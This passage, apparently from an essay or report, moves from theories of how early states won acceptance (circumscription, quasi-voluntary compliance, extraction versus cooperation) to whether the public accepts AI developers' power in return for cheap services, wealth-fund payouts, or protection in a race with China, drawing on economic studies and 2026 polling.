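This led Tilly to adopt the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's definition of legitimacy, which leaves out ordinary subjects almost entirely. On this definition, an authority is legitimate to the extent that other authorities will probably back its decisions. This differs from the belief that Weber described, and a ruler could have either without the other. For example, nobles and neighbouring monarchs may all recognise a king whose peasants think him a usurper.

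Ordinary people influenced how they were ruled even where rulers did not consult them. When they resisted vigorously, rulers conceded rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which limited what rulers could do afterwards. Such resistance was far more effective when people allied with parts of the ruling class. The English Revolution, for example, changed political institutions much more than any rebellion under the Tudors, partly because the gentry opposed Charles I.

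Tilly acknowledged that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name". He meant it as an analogy worth exploring and limited it to European national states, which appeared thousands of years after the first states.

### Whether people could leave

Carneiro tried to explain those first states by looking at what happened to people who lost a war. In the Amazon basin, farming villages were usually at least 10 or 15 miles apart, even in relatively dense areas, and forest suitable for gardens surrounded them. They often fought, mostly for revenge, women or prestige. A defeated village could move deeper into the forest and live about as well as before, so the victors could not make it pay tribute.

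On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in about 78 short, narrow valleys with mountains behind them, the sea in front and desert on both sides. As their numbers grew, they began to fight over land, and the losers had nowhere to go. The victors might let them stay on their land in return for regular tribute, which they could provide only by growing more food than before. Villages combined in this way into chiefdoms, each ruled by one chief, and stronger chiefdoms then conquered weaker ones until a single ruler held the whole valley. Carneiro called this the circumscription theory, and argued that the valleys of the Nile, the Indus, and the Tigris and Euphrates had confined people in a similar way.

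The people in this story keep obeying because their alternatives are to die or to move into the desert. Hume made a related point in *Of the Original Contract*, against the view that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He wrote that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, although he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

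People can submit to a ruler even when they are able to leave. Chiefdoms also arose along the Amazon, with hundreds of miles of open forest behind them. Carneiro attributed this to the rich soil that yearly floods left on the riverbanks and to the river's plentiful fish and turtles. People who lost a fight over the riverbank could have walked inland, but many submitted to a chief so that they could stay by the river.

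In 1970, Carneiro admitted that his account of Peru was a reconstruction. Carneiro (2012), in *The Circumscription Theory*, gave up the claim that natural barriers were essential to the rise of chiefdoms and states. The Olmec and the Maya developed large chiefdoms, if not full states, without them. He now thought that barriers speed up the process. But he still insisted that communities give up their independence only under force or the threat of it, and said he had yet to find a chiefdom or a state that arose without war.

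In *Against the Grain*, the American political scientist Scott (2017) doubted that early farmers were so firmly trapped. He described southern Mesopotamia as a wetland rich in fish, birds and game, where people had settled and could feed themselves long before any state existed. Scott argued that scholars who pictured early farmers crowding into a few oases and river valleys had wrongly assumed that Mesopotamia was as dry when agriculture began as it has been in recent times.

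On Scott's account, early states brought taxes, forced labour, conscription and epidemics, so many people stayed away from them or fled to the marshes, hills and grasslands. Rulers replaced the people they lost with captives from war, and Scott thought they built some of their walls as much to keep taxpayers in as to keep raiders out. When a state collapsed, many of its subjects may have been better off.

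Carneiro and Scott agree that people stay under a ruler when leaving is hard, but they disagree about how often it was hard. The evidence cannot settle this, because villagers who slipped away to the hills left few traces and the scribes who kept written records worked for the state. If Scott is even partly right, some of the people who remained may have thought the king's rule was rightful, some may have valued what they got from it, and others had not found a way out.

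### Paying because others pay

Rulers cannot afford to force every taxpayer to pay. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), Margaret Levi studied how rulers dealt with this problem in places ranging from the Roman Republic to twentieth-century Australia. She assumed, as Olson did, that rulers want as much revenue as they can get. They can collect more, and more cheaply, if most people pay without officials having to pursue them.

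Levi called this quasi-voluntary compliance. It is voluntary because people choose to pay when they could often get away with not paying, and only "quasi" because the state punishes the evaders it catches. She argued that people comply when they believe that the ruler will keep his side of the bargain and that other people are paying as well.

If a ruler asks a hundred households for ten bushels of grain each to build a canal, a household that wants the canal may still hold back for fear that its neighbours will cheat and the canal will be left half-built. Catching and fining a few cheats reassures the other households that they aren't being taken advantage of, so punishment matters even to people who want to contribute. Households can also quickly stop contributing if the ruler spends the grain on a palace, or if they hear that the richest families have stopped.

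Levi comes closer than Olson to explaining approval, because in her account taxpayers care about fairness as well as what they get. They will pay if they think the deal is reasonable and the ruler is keeping it, even if they do not think he has a right to rule.

Tilly reports that British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, almost three times the French level. This seems to fit Levi's argument, since a state with a parliament could collect more if its taxpayers trusted the bargain. But trust may have had little to do with it, because Tilly also points out that Britain raised more of its money from customs and excise duties, which cost less to collect than taxes on land. Levi's evidence also comes from states that were already well established, so it shows better how rulers keep subjects paying than how they first got them to pay.

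### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Nobody has data on villages before and after the first kings arrived, because functioning states are older than most statistics. In *On the Origins of the State*, the economist Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) instead studied the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed groups had taken control of villages and mines that the government could not protect. For an earlier draft, *On the Origins of States*, he organised teams that worked with village elders and households to collect data on violent groups, village by village, in 380 war-torn areas.

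His test compared two minerals. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is too bulky for a miner to hide, while gold is easy to hide. If armed men settle down to tax, a sudden rise in demand for coltan should draw them to the coltan mines, where they can see what comes out of the ground. A similar rise in demand for gold should not draw them to the gold mines, because miners could hide their output.

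In outline, one study found that armed groups built something like small states wherever they could collect revenue. When demand for coltan rose, they set up illegal customs posts at the mines and provided protection there. When demand for gold rose, they settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings, and introduced mining permits, taxes and administrations of their own.

Sánchez de la Sierra's study is strong evidence for extraction as a motive, since the armed groups followed what they could tax. It also supports Olson's claim that people can benefit from a bandit who stays, because having a stationary bandit from a militia or the Congolese army increased welfare. Sánchez de la Sierra warns that this depends on the group's goals, so an armed ruler is not necessarily better than none.

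In *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues later tested whether a ruler's restraint depends on expecting to stay. By 2009, armed groups were taxing, administering and protecting remote villages. An international military operation then made it permanently impossible for them to collect regular taxes there. The researchers found that the groups turned to seizing property by force from the villagers they had protected. They behaved like the ruler in the numerical example who expects no future revenue and takes the whole harvest.

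The Congo studies show that armed men can create the functions of a state for their own profit. The first states may have begun differently, since the armed groups in Congo, unlike the first kings of Mesopotamia, lived alongside an existing government and sold into a world market.

### Rivers, canals and cereals

Allen and colleagues studied southern Iraq, where many scholars locate the first states. The Tigris and the Euphrates have reached their present courses through six sudden shifts since 5000 BC, according to Broadstreet's *The origins of government and the state*. When a river moved away, farmers who had privately watered their fields from it needed a canal, which required many workers and some way of making everyone contribute.

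If rulers arise to seize a surplus, they should lose interest in land that has just dried out because a river changed course. If people create governments to solve shared problems, they should be more likely to create one there. Allen and colleagues tested these theories using archaeological data that covered the same area over thousands of years. They found that a river's shift away from a place led to the formation of a state, the construction of canals and the payment of tribute. They interpret this as support for the cooperative theory.

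This is the best evidence that exchange played a part in the origin of government. It is less clear that people entered the exchange freely. Whoever organises a canal can also cut off the water, so a government that began by meeting a need would soon have been able to force people to pay tribute. Forced and voluntary tribute would look much the same to an archaeologist. *Institutional Adaptation to Environmental Change* (Heldring, Allen and Bertazzini, 2019), an earlier version of the research, also found that river shifts reduced the density of settlement. Some people may have moved away, in which case those who stayed and paid tribute perhaps had more choice than Carneiro's defeated villagers.

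The result also reopens the question of whether irrigation created the state. Carneiro rejected that theory because archaeologists had found that states in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico developed well before large-scale irrigation. The result from Allen and colleagues is compatible with that evidence, because a few settlements could have needed a common authority to dig a local canal long before any king managed a large network of them.

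The economists Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, found evidence suggesting that early states arose by extracting food from farmers. They argue that states formed where food was easy to take, whereas the conventional view is that they formed because farming produced a surplus that could support kings and officials. Farmers have to harvest cereals at a particular time and then store them, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. Roots such as cassava are harder to take because they can stay in the ground until a family needs them and rot soon after harvest.

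To test this, they had to account for the possibility that states caused people to grow grain, since a ruler might well insist on a crop he could tax. They therefore used differences in how well land suits cereals compared with roots and tubers, since rulers could not choose what their land suited. Across several data sets covering thousands of years, growing cereals led to more hierarchy, meaning more levels of authority above the local community. They found no similar effect of more productive land.

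This fits what happened in Congo, where armed men went to the coltan they could see. It does not rule out that people accepted rule in exchange for protection, because thieves can take stored grain as easily as a tax collector can. *Cereals, appropriability, and hierarchy* (Mayshar, Moav and colleagues, 2015) summarizes the team's earlier work, which attributes hierarchy to the greater ability of both robbers and an emerging elite to seize crops. Grain farmers had more to gain from a protector than cassava farmers did, and were also easier for him to exploit.

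The findings on rivers and on cereals may both be right. Grain could explain why states arose in regions like Mesopotamia and not in regions where people lived on root crops, while the loss of a river could explain where within Mesopotamia people formed states.

### What the subjects thought

All of these researchers measured what rulers built and what people paid, and it is hard to infer from that what anyone believed. Some scholars think that belief came first. According to Carneiro, the Dutch ethnologist Henri Claessen holds that a state cannot form without an ideology that leads the less fortunate to accept their modest position. The archaeologist Bruce Trigger thought that fear of the gods was the main reason an exploited majority first went along with inequality.

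Carneiro thought that power came before acceptance. In his revised account, allied villages gave a war leader almost unlimited authority while the fighting lasted. As wars became more frequent, he used this authority more often, and eventually he kept it in peacetime with the help of warriors who had profited from serving him. Even if people did not at first recognise him as their rightful chief, they probably recognised his successor, most likely his son. La Boétie similarly argued that people come to accept a ruler through habit.

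A ruined temple would look the same whether villagers built it out of devotion or because the chief's men were watching. Royal inscriptions are even less help because, as Olson remarked, autocrats of all kinds usually claim that their subjects want them to rule. Researchers in Congo could at least talk to people living under armed groups, but villagers have good reason to be careful about what they say when a stranger asks about the militia at the local mine.

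## Acceptance in return for material benefit

Early rulers could offer protection or water, and few of their subjects could refuse. AI developers can offer something closer to a bargain, since most people can do without a chatbot. They provide cheap and useful services, they may be able to take credit for economic growth, and some propose to share their wealth with the public. People may tolerate the developers' power for fear of losing these benefits, but they have this reason only if they think the benefits depend on that power. A commuter who likes her train need not defend the company that runs it if another company would run it just as well.

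### What cheap services are worth to users

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. A student who would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot but pays $20 has a surplus of $10. If the chatbot is free, her surplus is $30, and none of it appears in the company's revenue or in GDP.

Economists can't observe the most that people would pay for a free product, so they ask how much money people would want in return for giving it up. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) did this on a large scale for various digital goods in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI in *What is Generative AI Worth?* In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange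 for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

A single yes or no reveals little about one person, but across the sample the share who refuse falls as the offer rises. The researchers fitted a curve to these shares. For an offer of p dollars, they modelled the probability of acceptance as

1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p)),

where α and β are numbers estimated from the answers. Half of users would accept an offer of e^(−α/β) dollars, which is the median value. The mean value is the area under the curve of refusals between $0 and $500. If everyone refused offers below $100 and accepted offers above it, for example, that area would be $100.

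The mean was $124.50 a month and the median about $11. Multiplying the mean by 12 months and by 115 million adult users gives a surplus of $172 billion a year. The team's online tracker, Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The average value per user has fallen slightly since March, so the increase since then came from new users.

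Developers collect only a small part of this value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on generative AI in 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate, by two of the researchers, that the American surplus was $97 billion in 2024, against about $7 billion in revenue. This is normal for a new technology. The economist William Nordhaus found that innovators kept around 3% of the social returns from major advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

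Users share the surplus very unevenly. About 12% of respondents refused even the highest offer. The calculation counts each of them at $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50, nearly half of the measured surplus. Half of all users would give up AI for a month for about $11. People who use AI regularly value it most, and people who use it for work value it more than those who don't.

The answers were also hypothetical, since nobody lost access. In some earlier experiments by members of the same team, participants knew they might really have to give up the service, which gave them a reason to answer carefully.

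The researchers asked about giving up every AI tool at once, which matters more for the question of acceptance. Someone who would want $124 to give up all of them might give up one for almost nothing, because she could switch to another. The researchers found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and think the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. The $183 billion is therefore an estimate of what Americans would lose if AI tools disappeared. They would lose much less if a government broke up one developer or regulated its models, provided the others kept selling. The surplus is a weak reason for people to want a few companies to control AI, even though it is a good reason to want the technology.

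The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that AI's benefits go to companies and not to workers or the public, and asks why society would ever accept "this bargain". The surplus estimates suggest that people who choose to use chatbots do benefit. But AI Now is mostly concerned with people who did not choose AI, such as employees whose managers use it to supervise them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such effects.

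Even people who find AI convenient may not feel that it has made them richer. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 American adults, half agreed that AI had made their daily life easier. Only 12% thought AI companies had improved their personal finances, while 25% thought the companies had worsened them.

### Taking credit for growth

Performance legitimacy rests on results, such as growth or safety, rather than on how the power-holder came to power. The Chinese emperor, as Weber described him, depended on it and had to do penance for floods. Many modern governments that do not hold free elections depend on economic growth in much the same way.

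Acceptance based on a belief that rulers are competent is in principle more durable than acceptance in exchange for benefits, because people who hold that belief may forgive a bad year. Evidence about downturns can therefore help to distinguish the two.

Political upheaval damages the economy, so a correlation between upheaval and weak growth doesn't by itself show that weak growth causes upheaval. *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?* (Burke and Leigh, 2010) therefore used changes in growth caused by the weather and commodity prices. Across 154 countries between 1963 and 2007, faster growth made a move towards democracy less likely in the short run, and contractions after bad weather made one more likely. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) found that democratic institutions in sub-Saharan Africa tended to improve after low rainfall.

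Rulers don't cause droughts, so these people were probably not revising their opinion of the government's competence. They may have supported it for the income, or protest may have become less risky once they had less to lose. Either way, the loyalty these rulers gained from growth seems to have been less lasting than the word "legitimacy" suggests.

A ruler can also survive without growth. Robert Mugabe stayed in power in Zimbabwe through a decade of economic collapse and hyperinflation, until the army removed him in 2017. Like Hume's sultan, he needed his soldiers' loyalty more than the public's. Suharto, by contrast, governed Indonesia for about three decades while its economy grew quickly, and resigned within a year of the start of the Asian financial crisis in 1997.

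AI developers also struggle to get credit for growth. Wolfers (2002), in *Are Voters Rational?*, found that voters in American oil-producing states tended to re-elect their governors when the oil price rose and remove them when it fell, although governors do not set the oil price. If AI makes the economy grow, voters may similarly credit whoever is president. A patient cured by an AI-designed drug may credit her doctor. A developer is easier to blame for a layoff if the employer says AI is the reason.

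So far, developers rely more on promised benefits than on achieved ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's effects do not yet fully appear in GDP and productivity statistics. In the Verasight survey, 61% of adults were at least somewhat excited about AI's potential benefits for scientific research and 57% about those for healthcare, but only 41% agreed that AI was having a positive impact on society overall. Hope may make people more patient with the companies, but those who have heard promises of medical breakthroughs may also be harder to satisfy with better chatbots.

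### When a government pays its people

A government can also give people money. Political scientists call a state a rentier state if it gets much of its income from outside sources, typically by selling oil, and so has little need to tax its population. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) examined data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East.

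Ross considered three explanations. A government with oil can keep taxes low and spending high, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how they are governed. It can also pay for more police and soldiers. Finally, oil may enrich a country without bringing the education and new kinds of work that have helped people elsewhere to organise. He found some support for all three, but only low taxes and high spending amount to buying consent.

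Haber and Menaldo (2011) disputed this pattern in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little to help rulers until their governments controlled the profits.

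*The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* (Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef, 2009) models authoritarian bargains, in which citizens give up political rights in return for economic security. In the model, an autocrat can discourage a citizen from rebelling by offering her payments, political influence or both.

Suppose rebelling is worth 10 to her after accounting for the danger. The ruler can prevent rebellion with payments worth 10, or with payments worth 6 and influence that she values at 4. If his income falls and he can afford only 6, he has to give her some influence or make rebellion more dangerous. Data on 80 non-democratic countries between 1975 and 1999 broadly fitted the model, though the results varied with the type of dictatorship.

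As uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced around $130 billion in new spending, including housing and benefits. The kingdom had no uprising on the scale of Egypt's. But the package also paid for tens of thousands of new security jobs, so it is hard to tell how much of the calm was due to the benefits and how much to policing.

Alaska is an example of direct payments in a democracy. The state has saved surplus oil revenue in its Permanent Fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982 (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). The fund now holds $91 billion. The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 per person in 2022 and is $1,200 in 2026.

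Alaskans treat this money as something they are owed. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend part of the fund's earnings on state government. When Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016 to help cover a budget shortfall, opponents sued him. They lost, but Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising full payments. A rentier state hopes its payments will keep citizens quiet. The dividend has done nearly the opposite by giving Alaskans a reason to watch the politicians who control the fund, probably because Alaskans could already vote. They may also feel little gratitude to the oil companies, since the dividend comes from the state.

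### Proposals to share AI companies' wealth

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a similar fund, called a Public Wealth Fund, that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. OpenAI presents the policy paper as "early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens, but the paper leaves open who would finance it. Other developers have made similar suggestions. A summary of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, quotes Anthropic on national funds "with stakes in AI" and Elon Musk on a "universal high income" paid by the federal government.

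In one version of the idea, companies would donate shares to the government. Nolan (2026) writes in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly been pitching government ownership to officials since early 2025, and that President Trump suggested it in June 2026. Industry sources expected donations of 1% to 5%. Nolan points out that a small donation before OpenAI sells shares to the public would cost the company relatively little and earn it a lot of political goodwill.

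The public would receive little money from a 5% stake in OpenAI. Investors valued the company at about $850 billion at the time, so the stake would be worth about $42.5 billion. If the fund holding it paid out 5% of its value each year, each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would get about $6 a year.

Critics also doubted OpenAI's motives. Tech Policy Press described the paper as marketing presented as policy, and Goldman (2026) reported that some critics saw it as cover for avoiding regulation. Futurism objected that a fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, and said the government could expand unemployment insurance instead.

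*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes a bill that would go much further. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of half their stock. His office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. Most of this value would come from companies other than the model developers, because the tax also covers providers of data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. Half of OpenAI's stock would make up only about 6% of the fund.

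The payments are less certain than the estimate suggests. Munis (2026), in *Make AI work for ordinary people*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. A fund that receives no dividends from its companies would have to sell shares to pay out 5% a year, and the public would gradually lose the votes attached to those shares.

Those votes are the main difference from a donation. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use them to block company decisions it thought harmful. Altman told Sanders he agreed with public ownership but could not support a 50% stake. His position is understandable if a company sees a fund as a way to keep its power, since a shareholder with half the votes could take much of that power away.

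Ownership could still make the public more tolerant. Someone who receives $1,000 a year from AI companies has a reason to oppose a rule that would cut the companies' profits, even if she would otherwise favour it. If a commission slowed development, as Sanders hopes it could, it would have to explain the smaller cheques. Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging* reports a related warning from the research organisation Windfall Trust that earning the highest return for citizens conflicts with keeping influence over advanced AI.

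### What the 69% supported

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that 69% of Americans wanted to force AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, wrote that a formerly radical idea was now a majority position. The figure comes from the same June survey of 1,690 adults by Verasight, a polling company that pays members of its own panel to answer questions. Verasight says it conducted the interviews on June 18 and 19. Sanders introduced his bill on June 18, so few respondents can have heard much about it.

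Verasight split its sample at random. It told 849 people that "a Senator" had proposed requiring AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public, and 69% supported this. It told the other 841 that the proposal came from Sanders, and 64% supported it. The difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 4 points for each half. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 59% of Republicans supported the proposal when the question left out Sanders's name and 48% when it included it.

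Only 21% of respondents strongly supported the transfer, and the rest of the 69% supported it moderately. The question had no neutral or "not sure" option. When Verasight asked the same people who should have the final say in disputes over AI safety and included a "not sure" option, 35% chose it. Many people who "somewhat" supported the transfer may have had no settled opinion about it.

In a poll that Verasight ran two weeks earlier, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), people could choose as many policies as they liked from a list. The most popular was a tax on AI to fund a dividend, but only 40% chose it. The results do not conflict, because a tax and a transfer of stock are different policies. Still, people seem less eager to share AI's wealth when they have to pick the idea from a list.

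The 69% is poor evidence that people would accept the companies' power in return for money. The question mentioned no payment and described something the government would take from the companies, not something the companies would give. Other answers in the survey suggest that people want control too. Letting the federal government block the release of a dangerous AI system had 81% support, and 49% wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes, while 15% preferred the companies. Only 9% thought that companies' own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public.

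If the two halves of the sample were alike, at least half of adults must have supported both the stock transfer and the power to block a release. They appear to want a share in the companies as well as limits on them. But the stock question did not mention voting rights either, so some respondents may have thought only of the money. Benjamin Leff, Verasight's chief executive, read the result this way, telling CNBC that the public sees such funds as a way to distribute the industry's gains. To test this, a pollster could offer some people a yearly payment without votes and others votes without a payment. If most people took the payment and then dropped their demand for regulation, that would be much better evidence that they accept the companies' power in return for money.

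### Small gains, large losses

Benefits that are large in total may win little acceptance if they are spread thinly and the losses fall on a few people. Suppose that 1,000 people in a town each gain $140 a year from AI, roughly what the median user would want in return for giving it up for a year, and that two others lose jobs paying $60,000 a year. The gains total $140,000 and the losses $120,000, so the town is $20,000 better off. But hardly anyone will go to a meeting to defend $140 a year, while the two who lost their jobs have a strong reason to campaign, and their former colleagues may worry that they are next. Households whose power bills rise because of a nearby data centre are in a similar position, which may be why people who use AI also vote against data centres.

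An equal dividend of $1,000 a year would not make up for a lost job, since it would replace only about six days of a $60,000 salary. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that around 15 million American workers could lose their jobs over a ten-year transition to AI, although he expects the losses to be temporary. A government could pay more to the people who lose most, but it would have to choose to do so. Schena notes that income from the American government's existing shareholdings returns to the government with no defined purpose, and he sees no current rule that would direct money from AI shares to displaced workers.

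People may also doubt that the benefits will last. A developer can raise the price of its chatbot or stop offering a free version, and the large surplus may leave much room to do so. If every AI tool cost $11 a month more, about half of users might decide that it was no longer worth the money. At present, a developer that raised prices alone would probably lose customers to rivals. Cheap services therefore depend partly on competition, and would be least secure if one company became powerful enough to ignore it.

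A public fund offers more protection, because a company cannot take back shares it has handed over. But the shares can lose value, and politicians can cut the payments, as happened in Alaska in 2016. Alaskans could at least vote against those politicians at the next election. People who have only a company's promise to share its future wealth would have no such remedy, and the promise might be even less reliable if the company no longer needed them as workers or customers.

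## Acceptance in return for security and order

Hobbes thought that people owe a ruler obedience only while he can protect them. AI developers and their political allies offer two kinds of protection that could win acceptance in a similar way. The first is protection from foreign rivals, above all China, which might build the most capable AI first. The second is protection from dangers that AI itself creates, such as automated cyberattacks. The first is a reason to let the leading companies build faster, and the second is a reason to let them decide who may use what they build, so both keep the same few companies in charge.

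### The race with China

People who make the race argument assume that the most capable AI will bring large military and economic advantages. China has strong AI companies, so if American law slows American developers, Chinese ones may overtake them. They conclude that, because only a few American companies have the money and computing capacity to stay ahead, the United States should let those companies grow and regulate them lightly.

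President Trump has declared that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" (quoted in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have also argued that regulation puts the American lead at risk, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). AI developers, who have an obvious interest in this argument, use it too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites major AI companies' responses to the government's request for advice on its AI Action Plan, and concludes that the companies had thoroughly adopted the language of national security.

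Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology industry used the idea of a race with China to seek military partnerships, lighter regulation and export controls. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says in the article that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article acknowledges that some people who make the argument sincerely fear China.

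The last step of the argument is the hardest to defend, because someone who wants the United States to lead might still prefer that a public agency build the most capable models, or that the companies build them under strict rules. Fear of China is also a reason for some limits on the companies. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats backed controls on exporting AI software and hardware to adversaries. Such controls would cost American companies sales.

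When pollsters ask only whether American leadership in AI matters, most people say it does. Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72% rated the importance of U.S. leadership at 6 or more out of 10. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important and 34% called it somewhat important. The total of 77% is close to Gallup's figure, but the split suggests that many of these people do not feel strongly. Older people cared most, with 56% of those aged 65 and over calling leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

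Polls show that most Americans put careful AI development above staying ahead of other countries, but they don't measure whether people would accept losing the lead. In a September 2026 Ipsos poll for Reuters, 73% of Americans said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world, as The Straits Times reported. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The cautious answer was easy to give in both polls because respondents could assume that the United States would stay ahead anyway.

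Two other pollsters were more explicit that restricting AI could mean falling behind. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might hand the lead to China. Swartz, who works for the firm, reports that a majority still preferred the rules, and that more Republicans supported them than opposed them. In September, Politico asked 2,064 adults about slowing down and potentially falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary that people were split on whether this was acceptable, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *Poll* (The Blaze, 2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted to continue and 22% did not know. Respondents on the right favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, and those on the left by 58% to 28%.

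Support for caution therefore falls from about three-quarters to about half as the trade-off becomes clearer. Part of the drop probably has nothing to do with China, since a pause is more drastic than a careful approach. Consistent with this, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, had earlier found that the prospect of Chinese leadership in AI softened support for restrictions, but that only a minority favored rapid development. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an older survey experiment, showed Americans different messages about an arms race with China. Most of the messages did little to change their preferences, but one made people less willing to invest in military AI.

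People can want their country to compete in AI and still distrust the companies developing it. In a September survey for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Sada El-Balad's *استطلاع* ("Poll"), an Arabic news report on the same survey, adds that 69% thought it important to keep competing with China and that 81% put safety before staying ahead. The first two figures imply that at least 43% distrusted these leaders and also thought it important to keep competing.

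Many Americans also doubt that the companies have delivered the lead they promise. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, while a third were not sure. This could make people more willing to help American companies catch up, or it could equally make them doubt the protection those companies offer. Fear of Chinese AI also doesn't stop Americans from using it. RAND notes that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, its chatbot became the most downloaded app on both Apple's and Google's app stores.

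### How far foreign threats help leaders

Governments have sometimes gained much support when their countries were in danger. The political scientist John Mueller studied these surges, known as rallies round the flag, in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970). He expected a rally when an event was international, directly involved the United States and its president, and was specific, dramatic and sharply focused.

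The attacks of September 11, 2001, fitted this description exactly. In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51% just before the attacks to 86% within days and 90% soon afterwards. It took about two years to fall back to its starting level, and rose again during that time when the United States invaded Iraq.

Rallies on that scale are rare. Bradley Lian and John Oneal examined 102 occasions between 1950 and 1984 when the United States used military force, and found that the president's approval barely changed on average (*Presidents, the Use of Military Force, and Public Opinion*, 1993).

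One explanation for the difference is patriotism, which a large attack arouses more than a small naval deployment does. The political scientist Richard Brody gave another in *Assessing the President* (1991). At the start of some crises, opposition politicians have little information and keep quiet, so the public hears mostly praise for the president. The rally fades once these politicians start criticising him again.

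The race with China fits neither explanation well. It has gone on for years without one dramatic event, and prominent politicians disagree about it in public. The Straits Times names Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, as supporters of federal action on AI. Trump has resisted a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage, but there is no sign that the public has rallied behind him. In the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, though some of them would presumably disapprove of anything he did.

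In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), Rachel Myrick studied congressional speeches and opinion polls and ran a survey experiment that emphasised a threat from China. She found little evidence that external threats reduce division between the American parties. People's responses depended largely on the political climate in which they heard about the threat.

A sudden attack by a foreign power using AI might have a much larger effect. Even then, a rally in public support would most likely benefit the president, who speaks for the country in a crisis. A developer would gain indirectly if the president used his new popularity to shield it from regulation.

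### A few developers or many

The offer of protection from AI itself depends partly on how many developers there are. Suppose that each developer with a dangerous model has a 2% chance every year of letting someone steal or misuse it with disastrous results, independently of the others. With n developers, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^n.

If each developer runs a 2% risk, the combined risk is about 6% for three developers and 45% for thirty. Each of the three would have to run a risk of about 18%, nine times as high, for them to be as dangerous together as the thirty.

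A government can watch three companies more closely than thirty. It can fine companies or shut them down, and they have reputations to lose. It has much less control over someone who has downloaded a powerful model and runs it on their own computers, because nobody can recall the copy.

But this calculation treats all disasters as equally large, even though one company's failure affects more people when three companies supply everyone. It also counts only accidents and misuse by outsiders, so the 6% excludes the risk that a developer uses its position to dominate everyone else.

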